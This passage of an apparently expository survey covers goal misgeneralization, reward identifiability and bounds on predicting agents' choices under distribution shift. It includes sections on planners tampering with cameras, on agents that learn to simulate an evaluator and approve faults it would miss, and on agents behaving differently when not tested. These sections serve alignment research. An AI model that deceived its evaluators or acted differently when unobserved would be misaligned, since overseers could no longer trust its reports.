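- If the model omits the coin, the agent can't have low regret on U under all shifts. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the agent pursues the exit. It may pursue the coin and wrongly believe that coins always lie by exits.
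- If the model includes the coin, little follows. The theorem gives a minimum that an agent must know, and nothing stops an exit-seeking agent from learning more.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of coin-seeking agents and 60% of exit-seeking agents represent the coin's position. Finding this representation in an agent would multiply the odds that it seeks the coin rather than the exit by only 1.5. If a method that never misses the representation didn't find it, those odds would be divided by 4.

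Sometimes even the minimum that a robust agent must know is the same for both goals. If the agent can see the coin in the dark, the coin is evidence about where the exit is. The coin then affects the exit-seeking agent's score through the agent's decisions, so it is upstream of Ũ as well. A robust agent with either goal must then know how the coin, exit and draught are related, and the two agents' models can be identical. Something usually becomes a proxy because it correlates with the intended goal, so this overlap is probably common.

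*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, states that without further assumptions, one can't recover both an agent's model and its goal from its behaviour, because many pairings of the two fit the same behaviour. For example, the smoke-seeking alarm and the mistaken alarm both ring for machine smoke.

With further assumptions, recovery is sometimes possible. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) considers a decision maker who ranks interventions, including conditional ones such as "if the door is open, move the coin left, otherwise do nothing". If the ranking satisfies certain axioms, it matches a ranking by expected utility under some causal model, probability distribution and utility function. The decision maker's causal beliefs can be inferred from indifference between interventions. Someone who is indifferent between "raise interest rates" and "raise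 interest rates and also set unemployment to 6%" apparently believes that raising rates would bring unemployment to 6%, unless they don't care about unemployment at all. The model isn't always unique, and Halpern and Piermont characterize when it is.

Their result doesn't contradict Levine's, because it assumes far more data than training provides. The ranking covers every intervention on the variables, so it includes a direct comparison between reaching the coin without the exit and reaching the exit without the coin. The developers of the corridor game have never seen the agent make that choice. The axioms also require preferences that are consistent across all these comparisons, and a trained network may not have such preferences.

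### Learning to predict the evaluator

In the corridor game, the developers could check where the coin was. Friedl and colleagues developed Lemma 1 mainly for cases where developers can't check. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an introduction to the problem on the forum LessWrong, describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner that looks for actions whose predicted results look good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that the pictures look fine whatever has happened. The model may contain the information that the cameras were tampered with, and the problem is to train it to report this.

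Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is the value the system considers most probable. A football referee who wrongly believes the linesmen take bribes, and so overrules their correct call, is honest but not truthful. When an agent is sufficiently robust and its observations settle the question, truthful and honest answers coincide, because Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that the agent's model is close enough to the truth for its best guess to be right. Rewarding true answers therefore looks like a promising way to get honest ones.

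Developers can reward only what an evaluator judges to be true. Suppose a software engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and the system scores 1 when its answer matches the label. The system could learn to report whether the code is faulty, or it could become an evaluation simulator, which predicts what the engineer will conclude.

By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent simulates the evaluator, and so gives dishonest answers wherever it can predict such a mistake. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the engineer overlooks 70% of a certain kind of timing bug, and the system can see that a program contains one. Answering "correct" matches the label 70% of the time and answering "faulty" only 30%, so every optimal system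 answers "correct". If the engineer overlooked only 30% of these bugs, the honest answer would score better despite the occasional wrong label. A weaker system that couldn't recognize timing bugs, or couldn't predict which ones the engineer would miss, might remain honest.

This reward is badly specified because it favors dishonest answers. The developers could respond by training only on code simple enough for the engineer to label correctly. By Theorem 5.2, as long as the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator will conclude" have the same optimal policies there. If the evaluator would make mistakes somewhere outside training, the two utilities diverge, and by Lemma 1 an indifferent training method may output the evaluation simulator. Dishonest answers are therefore no longer certain once the labels are cleaned up, but they are still possible.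 The system could label every simple program correctly and later approve subtle faults that it recognizes but the engineer would miss.

Economists have long known how to get people to reveal private information. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But the bidders' utilities are fixed before the auction, and the winner actually receives the object. A deployed system answers questions when no reward follows, so its honesty depends on the utility it acquired in training. Friedl and colleagues therefore treat getting honest answers as a generalization problem.

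They summarize their result by saying that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty, even if the feedback is perfect. Like Lemma 1, this summary holds only for indifferent strategies. It also doesn't cover methods that inspect the system's internals and reward or penalize what they find. The framework assumes that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If a system represented programs in terms that no engineer uses, it would be unclear what would count as an honest answer to an engineer's question.

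### Training favours some goals over others

An obvious objection is that every real training method favors some solutions over others. With gradient descent, the architecture, the starting point and the order of the data all influence which solution it reaches. If these favor seeking the coin, the exit-seeking agent is possible in theory but would not arise in practice.

We can take this reply further, because arguments like Lemma 1 seem to prove too much. By the same reasoning, a classifier that labels every training photograph correctly may label new ones at random, since many functions fit the training data and do this. Levine cites a result by Zhang and colleagues that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. Yet trained networks predict well on new data from the same source, so the existence of bad solutions that fit the data is a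 poor guide to what training finds.

That success is less reassuring about goals than about photographs. New photographs from the same source resemble the old ones, so a network that has learned any reasonable regularity will usually do well on them. A distinguishing environment is by definition one where two regularities that both fit the training data lead to different behavior. "Go to the last cell" is as simple a rule as "go to the coin", and perhaps simpler. A preference for simple or natural solutions would rule out the agent that freezes or walks at random when the coin moves, but it would not rule out either of these rules.

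Bayes' rule makes the point more exact. After training, the odds between two goals are

P(U | data) / P(Ũ | data) = [P(data | U) / P(data | Ũ)] × [P(U) / P(Ũ)]

where P(U) and P(Ũ) represent how strongly the training method favours each goal before the rewards come in. Under perfect ambiguity, agents with either goal behave equally well in training, so the first ratio on the right is 1. If the method favours the coin by 9 to 1, the odds are still 9 to 1 after a million levels of flawless play. Training isn't literally Bayesian, but *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes a similar division for AI systems in general. It predicts a system's motivations from how strongly training selects for the behaviour they produce, and from "implicit priors", meaning everything else that makes some motivations more likely than others. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the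 behavioral selection model*, lists several motivations that all lead to the same behaviour. They include wanting reward for its own sake, wanting long-term power and behaving well in order to get it, and pursuing a patchwork of proxies. When selection can't separate them, the priors have to.

There is good evidence that such priors exist. In the maze experiments of *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, which features of an object agents later pursued depended on the features' salience and the order of the training stages. Work on other tasks also supports this. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) finds that early exposure to one kind of data changes how well a network can later fit another, and that larger networks are less sensitive to this. According to *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), a model pretrained on unbalanced data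 represents rare classes poorly, which limits what later reinforcement learning can achieve. Its evidence comes from a toy image task, and the extension to reasoning in language models is a hypothesis. Neither of the last two papers measures goals, but they make it implausible that the outcome of training depends only on which policies are optimal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results also show the influence of priors. They note that their theorem concerns what is possible and does not model inductive bias, so it can't predict how many distinguishing levels are enough. In their experiments with ordinary training, making about 1% of the levels distinguishing was enough to prevent misgeneralization in one game, while two others needed about 10%.

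Levine describes singular learning theory, which might one day make it possible to calculate these preferences. The theory measures how much of a network's parameter space comes within ε of a perfect fit. Apart from a logarithmic factor, this volume shrinks as ε^λ, so a smaller λ means that more parameter settings are nearly perfect. Suppose the networks that go to the last cell had λ = 10, those that go to the coin had λ = 11, and the two kinds were otherwise alike. At ε = 0.001, the first kind would fill about 1,000 times as much of the space. A Bayesian learner that started with no preference among parameter settings would then strongly favour the first kind, which has the wrong goal, even though both kinds earn full reward. Whether gradient descent behaves like such a learner is an open problem.

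The reply therefore works against reading Lemma 1 as a prediction that agents will misgeneralize. An agent that may goal misgeneralize need not do so, and under some training methods it may almost never do so. But developers can't dismiss the lemma just because training has biases. Indifference, as Friedl and colleagues define it, depends on what the developers know, so they would need evidence that their method's biases exclude the proxies that matter. For now, they would have to get that evidence largely by experiment. As *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) observes, even choosing an architecture or training method to suit a given dataset is still mostly trial and error.

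## Which training environments would separate the intended goal from its proxies

In the corridor game, a single level with the coin away from the end is enough to tell a coin-seeking agent from an exit-seeking one. Developers who suspect a particular proxy can build such levels. It is harder to choose training environments that also rule out proxies they haven't thought of.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, can help identify these environments. A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and the agent's utility is the sum of these numbers, usually discounted by a factor γ per step. Suppose an agent behaves optimally for the intended reward in every training environment. An observer can't rule out any reward function that would make this behaviour optimal, and the agent may be pursuing any of them. So if a set of environments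 would let an observer identify the reward, an agent that is optimal in all of them can't be pursuing a proxy.

### Differences that never matter

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the ambiguity that further environments can remove from the ambiguity that none can. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to the reward for every state, doesn't change which policy is best, so no environment can distinguish rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states from rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Observation also can't rule out that an agent values every state equally, because such an agent may do anything, including behave perfectly.

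Potential shaping is a less obvious change that makes no difference. It turns a reward R into

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, and Φ is any function of the state. Ignoring discounting, this could be a bonus of 5 for entering the kitchen and a charge of 5 for leaving it. A robot that walks in and out all day gains nothing. (Φ must be zero at the end of an episode, or the robot could finish in the kitchen and keep the bonus.) Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, so it poses no risk in deployment.

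### Two rewards that agree only in training

Other differences between rewards don't affect behavior in training but can affect it later. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the alternative is a sure reward of 0.8. One reward function gives 1 in either state, and another gives 2 in the first and 0 in the second. The action is worth 1 on average under both, so an agent with either reward function takes it. If the probability of the first state falls to 0.1, the action is still worth 1 under the first reward function but only 0.2 under the second, so an agent with the second would take the sure 0.8 instead.

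| Probability of the first state | Value if the states pay 1 and 1 | Value if they pay 2 and 0 | Do the best choices differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | No |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 | No |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | No |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | Yes |

Only environments where the probability is below 0.4 separate the two rewards. Developers who trained at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would vary the environment a lot but learn nothing about which reward the agent has.

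Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, classify the changes to a reward that cannot be detected from each kind of data. They call the change in this example an S′-redistribution, which moves reward between an action's possible outcomes but keeps the average the same. They prove that such changes can leave the reward almost unconstrained in a new environment. In the example, a reward of x in the first state and 2 − x in the second has an average of 1 in training, whatever the value of x. After the transition probabilities change, the average is 0.1x + 0.9(2 − x) = 1.8 − 0.8x, which can be any number. By their theorem, the same holds for every action whose transition probabilities have changed. The theorem applies only if the reward can vary with the outcome, because a reward that depends only on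 the state and the action leaves nothing to redistribute.

Asking people to compare outcomes can separate these rewards without a new environment. Someone with the first reward would be indifferent between the two outcomes, and someone with the second would prefer the first state. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between short stretches of behaviour can determine the reward for every possible transition, given unlimited data and people who make fewer mistakes when the difference in reward is larger. The frequency of mistakes shows how much better one option is, whereas error-free comparisons show only the order. Such comparisons help a system that learns a model of what people want, but they don't separate two agents that developers select purely for how they behave in the original environment.

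### Choosing environments to reveal a reward

Amin and Singh consider an observer who can rearrange the environment and watch what the agent does. In one maze, the agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little and pass through it when that doesn't lengthen the path. The observer can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, the observer also learns something about how much it values each.

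If the observer can impose any transition probabilities, a few environments are enough to learn how much the agent values each state. The observer first pairs up the states and lets the agent stay in one or switch to the other. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and the observer then finds the worst state in the same way. In every remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the observer adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Those odds give the state's value relative to the best and worst. With 100 states, about 21 environments give every value to within 1% of the range. Richens and Everitt's procedure also adjusts the odds of a mixture until the agent switches, but it infers probabilities from known values rather than values from known probabilities.

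Few real environments allow such freedom. In their experiments, Amin and Singh could only move the walls of a 10 × 10 maze in which one square was worth 10 and five were worth 1. With a single maze, the best standard method they tried misestimated the reward of at least one square by more than 5. It worked well to use a series of mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible.

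Fewer environments are enough if the agent's choices also show how strongly it prefers one action to another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume an agent that earns a small bonus, weighted by λ, for choosing randomly. It takes every action some of the time, and better actions more often. If λ = 0.2 in the earlier example, an agent with either reward takes the risky action 73% of the time when the two states are equally likely. When the first state's probability rises to 0.7, the agent with the first reward still takes it 73% of the time, but the agent with the second reward takes it 95% of the time. This difference separates the two agents, which would be impossible in that environment if each always took the action it preferred.

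Cao and colleagues describe every reward, as a function of state and action, that is consistent with such a policy π in one environment:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here T gives the transition probabilities and v(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state s onwards. The observer can choose any v, and each choice gives a different reward that fits the behaviour equally well. With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward has 400 values but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, so 100 remain free. Behaviour in a second environment, with other transition probabilities or another discount factor, gives a second equation for the same r. If the two environments differ enough, either the reward is determined up to a constant or no single reward fits both. The second result would show that the agent isn't maximizing any one reward of this kind.

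Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two equations into one linear system with two unknowns per state, one for each environment's v. The environments differ enough to identify the reward up to a constant exactly when the system's matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35.

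Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments identifies the reward if part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, as the weather does in real environments. An agent might value sunshine for its own sake, and since it can't affect the weather, none of its choices would show this. Such a hidden value is harmless until the agent gains some influence over the variable. A trading program that values a high share price for its own sake would behave normally while its trades were too small to move the market. If it later controlled enough money to move the price, it might push it up, and nobody could have predicted this from its earlier trades.

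Developers often don't need to identify the whole reward, because they care about particular deployments. Rolland and colleagues show that an agent's behaviour in two training environments determines the best policy in a third if and only if watching the agent in the third would reveal nothing more about its reward. If this condition fails, some reward function fits all the behaviour in training but leads to a worse policy in the third environment. In a windy grid with 400 states, the reward could never be identified, but behaviour under four different wind distributions was enough to predict the best policy under any other. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, behaviour in two environments with productivity shocks of size 0.02 and 0.04 was enough to predict the best policy in a third with shocks of 0.6.

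Developers can therefore use the test to choose training environments, but only for small problems where they know every transition probability, including those of the deployment environment. The test also requires training and deployment to have the same states and actions. If the probabilities are estimated, small errors can make a matrix appear to have full rank when it doesn't.

More recent work confirms that much depends on the choice of environment. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theory to continuous states and actions, showing that behaviour under fixed dynamics determines the reward only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in situations that never arise. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid layouts with the same kinds of cell. A reward learned in the first layout works in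 both, but one learned in the second may fail in the first. The result depends on how much the available routes differ in the features they cross. If every route crosses three grey cells, the learner cannot infer the value of a grey cell from the choice of route. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026), the learner creates different environments for the agent it observes, and the goal is a weaker kind of identification than exact recovery of the reward.

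### Feedback that fits the proxy better than the goal

An environment that separates the intended goal from a proxy provides evidence against the proxy only if the feedback there is accurate. An evaluator's mistakes can make the proxy fit the feedback better than the intended goal does, as with the engineer who overlooked timing bugs.

Imitation learning has a similar problem. In 2019 Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described a system that learns to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from video. If the video shows a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, the system can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. On the road it fails to brake for pedestrians, because the light comes on only after the driver has braked. The researchers called this causal confusion and pointed out that giving the system more information made it drive worse. Their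 remedy was to intervene, either by letting the system act and seeing how well it did or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations.

Reward models, which learn from people's comparisons to score behaviour, have the same weakness. Suppose people compare videos of a robot carrying a cup of water, and they want it not to spill. Slow runs spill less, so the model may learn to reward slowness. It would still predict new comparisons of similar videos well, but a robot trained to maximize its score would slow down until it hardly moved, far outside the range of the videos. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in several simulated tasks, where learned rewards had very low error on held-out comparisons, yet policies trained on them scored high on the learned reward and low on the true one.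 The problem was worse when irrelevant features correlated with the preferences, when the preferences contained errors, and when information about the state was missing. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a reward model has learned the intended goal, because optimizing its score itself shifts the environment.

A developer who suspects that slowness is a proxy can add pairs of videos with the same spillage but different speeds, and label them as ties. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava et al., 2025) builds similar pairs for models that score written answers. Some pairs differ in a quality that should matter, and others differ mainly in qualities that should not. Each pair works like a small distinguishing environment, but someone has to decide which qualities should matter.

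### Relationships that hold in every environment

Invariance methods try to find the proxy from the data. They assume that the proxy's relationship to the label changes between training environments while the true feature's relationship stays the same. Invariant causal prediction, an early method of this kind, searches for a set of variables that predicts the label the same way in every environment. It needs a list of meaningful variables, and its running time grows exponentially with their number, so it is impractical for images.

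*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a version for neural networks. The network learns a representation Φ of its input and a classifier w that acts on Φ. Training minimizes the total error across environments while requiring that the same w be the best classifier for Φ in each environment separately.

They tested the idea on Colored MNIST, a benchmark of coloured digits that Jalaldoust and Bareinboim later used to test their own method. The task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. The table shows how often each feature gives the right label.

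| What the predictor uses | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Minimizing the error over the pooled training data favours colour, which has an average accuracy of 85%. Using both features leads to the same decisions as using colour alone, because colour is right more often when the two disagree. This holds even in the second environment, where colour is right and the other feature wrong in 20% of all cases, and the reverse is true in 15%. Minimizing the worst training error also favours colour, because its lowest accuracy in training is 80%.

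The invariance requirement rules out colour because a red digit belongs to the class associated with red 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, so no single classifier based on colour is best in both. The same applies to any predictor that combines colour with shape. Only shape and the empty representation satisfy the requirement, and shape has the lower error. The method is appealing because the proxy doesn't have to fail in training; a small change in its reliability, from 90% to 80%, is enough to reject it before it falls to 10%.

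If colour were right 85% of the time in both training environments, it would also pass the test, and the method would make the same choice as ordinary error minimization. Two random halves of one dataset have this problem, however large they are. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that machine learning practice often destroys the useful differences between environments. For example, the makers of MNIST deliberately shuffled together digits from different groups of writers. Invariance can't help in the original corridor game either, because the proxy there is as invariant as the goal.

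In the experiment, ordinary training reached 87% accuracy in the training environments and 17% in the test environment. Invariant risk minimization reached 71% in training and 67% in the test environment. A network given only greyscale images, and so unable to use colour, reached about 73% in both.

Like Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's proposal for unknown causal graphs, the method assumes that whatever stayed stable in training will stay stable in deployment. If deployment changed how people wrote digits but colour stayed 90% reliable, the predictor that used only shape would be the wrong choice.

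### How many environments it takes

Colored MNIST has one proxy, and two environments are enough to expose it. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyse a model with dₑ unstable features, which are proxies whose relationship to the label differs between environments. If the input is a linear mixture of the stable and unstable features, invariant risk minimization finds the best invariant predictor when there are more than dₑ environments. With dₑ or fewer, its solution relies on unstable features, and some predictor that uses only those features has a lower training error than the best invariant one. If photographs had 1,000 unstable features, such as background, lighting and camera, developers would need 1,001 suitably different environments.

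Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for non-linear networks is even more pessimistic. They construct a predictor that almost satisfies the training objective and almost matches the invariant predictor on the training data. In environments far enough from training, it behaves like one trained by ordinary error minimization, and its accuracy is close to zero where the unstable correlations reverse. Like Lemma 1, this proves that a bad solution exists but doesn't show that gradient descent would find it. Still, a good score on the invariance objective is not proof of how a network will generalize.

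The version of the method that researchers can run is also flawed, because it checks only whether scaling all of a classifier's predictions up or down would reduce the error in each environment, not whether the whole classifier is the best one there. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where this check is too weak. Shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in every environment, while colour does so 80% and 75% of the time in training and 10% in the test. Truly invariant prediction has a test loss of 0.18, ordinary error minimization 0.28 and the practical method 0.38. All three make the same yes-or-no decisions, based on shape, but the practical method is the least confident when colour and shape conflict. Even infinitely many training environments of the same kind don't fix this.

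Tests on realistic data are also discouraging. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on the original method, compared nine algorithms on seven multi-environment datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Carefully implemented error minimization matched the best published results on all seven. This suggests that invariance methods add little on the kind of varied data developers usually have. It doesn't refute the principle, because the benchmarks may contain few proxies as strong and variable as colour in Colored MNIST.

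### What is achievable with too few environments

*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) shows how well any method could do when the training environments can't expose every proxy. The result is for linear prediction when hidden common causes affect both the features and the outcome. Each environment shifts the features in certain directions, and the data reveal the true coefficients only along those directions.

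Suppose a model predicts a crop's yield from temperature and humidity, and the training environments shift only the temperature. If humidity shifts in deployment, the worst-case error includes the term

γ′(C + |b|)²

where γ′ limits the squared size of the new shift, C is the largest true effect of humidity compatible with the data and a prior limit on its size, and b is the weight the model gives to humidity. The two are added because, in the worst case, the true effect has the opposite sign to the model's weight. With γ′ = 4 and C = 1, a model with b = 0.5 risks an extra error of 9, and a model that ignores humidity risks 4. No model can get below 4, so only an environment that shifts humidity could reduce it further.

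Humidity may predict well in ordinary conditions, so ignoring it isn't always best. Kostin and colleagues show that the best predictor uses features like humidity when new shifts are small, relies on them less as the possible shifts grow, and ignores them beyond a certain size. Existing robust methods protect only against larger versions of the shifts seen in training. Their worst-case error under shifts in new directions grows as fast as that of ordinary regression.

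Gene activity data showed a similar pattern. Kostin and colleagues predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. They trained on normal cells and on cells in which experimenters had switched off one of the three. When the test cells had the same gene switched off, the existing robust methods did best. When some of the test cells had a different gene switched off, those methods did worse than the predictor designed for unseen directions, and the gap widened as the share of such cells grew.

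## Bounds on what an agent will choose in an unseen environment

Developers who can't identify an agent's goal may still be able to rule out some of its choices, which is enough if those are the dangerous ones. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out when training data allow this. They assume an observer who sees the agent's inputs, decisions and resulting scores in training. The observer doesn't know the environment's mechanisms or what the agent believes about them, whereas work on reward identifiability usually assumes an observer who knows how the environment responds to each action.

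### What the observer assumes about the agent

Bellot and colleagues assume that an agent acts as if it had a structural causal model of its environment and chose the decision with the highest expected utility in that model. The model is only a description that fits the agent's behaviour, and it may be wrong about the world. They write Y for the utility, which lies between 0 and 1, and put a hat on anything calculated from the agent's model.

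An agent is grounded in an environment if its model gives the right distribution of all the variables, Y included, after each decision:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

For example, a grounded medical AI knows how often each treatment works in its training hospital, both overall and for patients with high blood pressure. It doesn't have to know whether blood pressure affects recovery. Grounding is therefore much weaker than the causal knowledge Richens and Everitt derive from robustness, and many causal models can satisfy it.

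Now suppose a shift σ changes the environment and the agent knows about it. The preference gap between two decisions is the difference between their expected utilities after the shift, according to the agent's model:

Δ(d over d*) = Ê[Y | do(σ, d), c] − Ê[Y | do(σ, d*), c]

Here c is what the agent observes before deciding, and d* is the decision that the observer hopes to rule out. If the gap is positive in every causal model that fits the training data, the agent won't choose d*. An agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. When there are only two decisions, weak and strong predictability are the same.

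### Ruling out a choice

Suppose a delivery robot chooses each day between a road and a shortcut through a yard, without knowing whether the yard's gate is open. In training, the gate was closed on 90% of days. On 85% of the days the robot took the road, the gate was closed and the parcel arrived on time. The same was true on 10% of the days it took the yard. The owner now locks the gate permanently and tells the robot.

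On days when the gate would have been closed anyway, the lock changes nothing, so a grounded robot must expect the same results as before on those days. On the other 10% of days, nobody has seen what would happen with the gate closed, so the robot may believe anything about the results. It must therefore expect the road to succeed at least 85% of the time and the yard at most 10% + 10% = 20% of the time. The preference gap is at least 0.65, so the observer can rule out that the robot will choose the yard.

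Theorem 1 is the general version. If the shift fixes Z at z, the utility is 0 or 1 and the agent observes nothing before deciding, the observer can rule out d* if and only if some other decision d satisfies

P_d(Y = 1, z) > P_d*(Y = 1, z) + 1 − P_d*(z)

The left side is the lowest success rate the agent could expect from d. The right side is the highest it could expect from d*, where 1 − P_d*(z) is the share of training cases in which Z had a value other than z. If no decision d meets the condition, one can construct two models that fit the training data, where d* is the better choice in only one of them.

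When the decision doesn't affect Z, the condition can hold only if z occurred in more than half of the training cases, because d's advantage in the cases where z occurred must exceed 1 − P(z) but can't exceed P(z). Shifts that change many variables at once often fail this test. For example, if a shift fixes seven independent variables, each at a value it had in 90% of training cases, all seven had those values together in only 48% of cases, so the observer can't rule out anything.

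Z might also be whether someone is testing the agent. If the agent can tell, and all the data come from tests, then "nobody is testing" has probability zero in the data, so the observer can't rule out any choice once the tests stop. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general argument to reach a similar conclusion, that when an agent's behaviour depends on signs of evaluation, hypotheses that agree on any finite set of tests can still differ elsewhere.

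If the agent does observe something, c, before deciding, the condition becomes

P_d(Y = 1, c, z) / [P_d(c, z) + 1 − P_d(z)] > [P_d*(Y = 1, c, z) + 1 − P_d*(z)] / [P_d*(c, z) + 1 − P_d*(z)]

This condition is harder to meet in unusual situations. Suppose the robot can see whether there is a queue on the road, and that on 5% of training days there was a queue and the gate was closed. Even if the road always worked on those days and the yard never did, a robot that sees a queue could expect the road to work as little as 0.05/0.15 = 33% of the time and the yard as much as 0.10/0.15 = 67%. It would expect this if it believed that locking the gate causes a queue on every day when the gate would have been open, and that only the yard works on those days. So an agent whose choices are predictable overall can still be unpredictable in a rare situation.

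### A medical AI that the observer can't predict

In Bellot and colleagues' example, an AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Z is the patient's blood pressure, recorded as 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if the patient does well. Each patient is in one of five equally likely hidden states. The AI was trained on ordinary patients, and doctors now want to use it for patients on a second drug that fixes Z at 1. The table shows what happens in training and in two models of patients on the drug.

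| Hidden state | Z in training | Y in training (treatment 0 / 1) | Y with Z fixed at 1, model A (0 / 1) | Y with Z fixed at 1, model B (0 / 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Success rate | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Models A and B agree on everything in training, where an AI with either one prefers treatment 1 if it can't see the patient's blood pressure. For patients taking the second drug, an AI with model A still chooses treatment 1, but an AI with model B chooses treatment 0.

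The bounds follow from states 1 and 4, in which Z is already 1 and the drug changes nothing. Treatment 1 works in both, so the AI must expect it to succeed at least 40% of the time. Treatment 0 works in only one of them, so the AI must expect it to succeed at least 20% of the time. In the other three states, the AI may expect either treatment to work always or never, so each figure could be as much as 60 percentage points higher.

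- The lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. Model B reaches it.
- The lowest possible gap in favour of treatment 0 is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8.

Both lower bounds are negative, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The observer could have known this without looking at the outcomes, since Z was 1 for only 40% of training patients. The data still exclude some beliefs, because without the data either gap could be as low as −1.

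This is the difficulty behind the causal hierarchy theorem, and *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives similar examples for agents that act step by step.

### More environments and vaguer shifts

Theorem 2 covers agents grounded in several environments, each of which already fixes some of the variables that the shift will fix. Suppose the robot's owner plans to lock the gate and switch off the yard's lights. If the gate was closed and the lights were off on only 40% of ordinary days, the observer can't rule out anything. But suppose the robot also trained for a while with the lights kept off, and the gate was closed on 90% of those days. The share of days about which the robot may believe anything then falls from 60% to 10%. If the success rates on those days match the earlier ones, the observer can rule out the yard.

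The observer can take the lower bound for one decision from one environment and the upper bound for another decision from a different one. Extra environments never loosen the bounds. Developers can use this when choosing training environments, by moving part of the way towards the deployment they expect.

The bounds so far depend on knowing exactly what the shift does. Theorem 3 shows that if an agent knows which variables will behave differently but not how, the preference gap between any two decisions can be anything from −1 to 1, whatever the training data.

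In the medical example, suppose doctors tell the AI only that blood pressure will work differently in the new hospital. The AI may conclude that every patient's blood pressure will be the reverse of what it would have been. It may also believe that treatment 1 works only for patients whose blood pressure doesn't reverse, and that treatment 0 works for everyone whose blood pressure does. These beliefs fit all the training data, and they imply that treatment 1 will always fail in the new hospital and treatment 0 will always succeed. Swapping the treatments gives beliefs that fit the data equally well but imply the opposite.

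A real AI would probably not believe anything so contrived, and the theorem doesn't imply that it would. Excluding such beliefs requires some knowledge of the agent beyond its training behaviour. Developers also often lack precise knowledge of the shift. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) compares two products built on the same language model. One passes on the model's first answer to a question about drug interactions, and the other makes the model collect the patient's history, medications and allergies first. Someone who tests only the model can't predict how the two products will differ.

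By Theorem 4, data on the new population can restore some predictability. Suppose doctors don't know why blood pressure differs among older patients, but they and the AI both have data showing that Z is 1 for 90% of them. Treatment 1 would fail for at most 60% of all older patients if their Z were 1. Even if all those failures fell among the 90% whose Z is 1, the treatment would still work for 30/90, or 33%, of that group. Treatment 0 would work for at most 80/90, or 89%, of the same group. The lowest possible value of treatment 1's success rate minus treatment 0's is therefore about −0.56, compared with −1 without any information about the shift.

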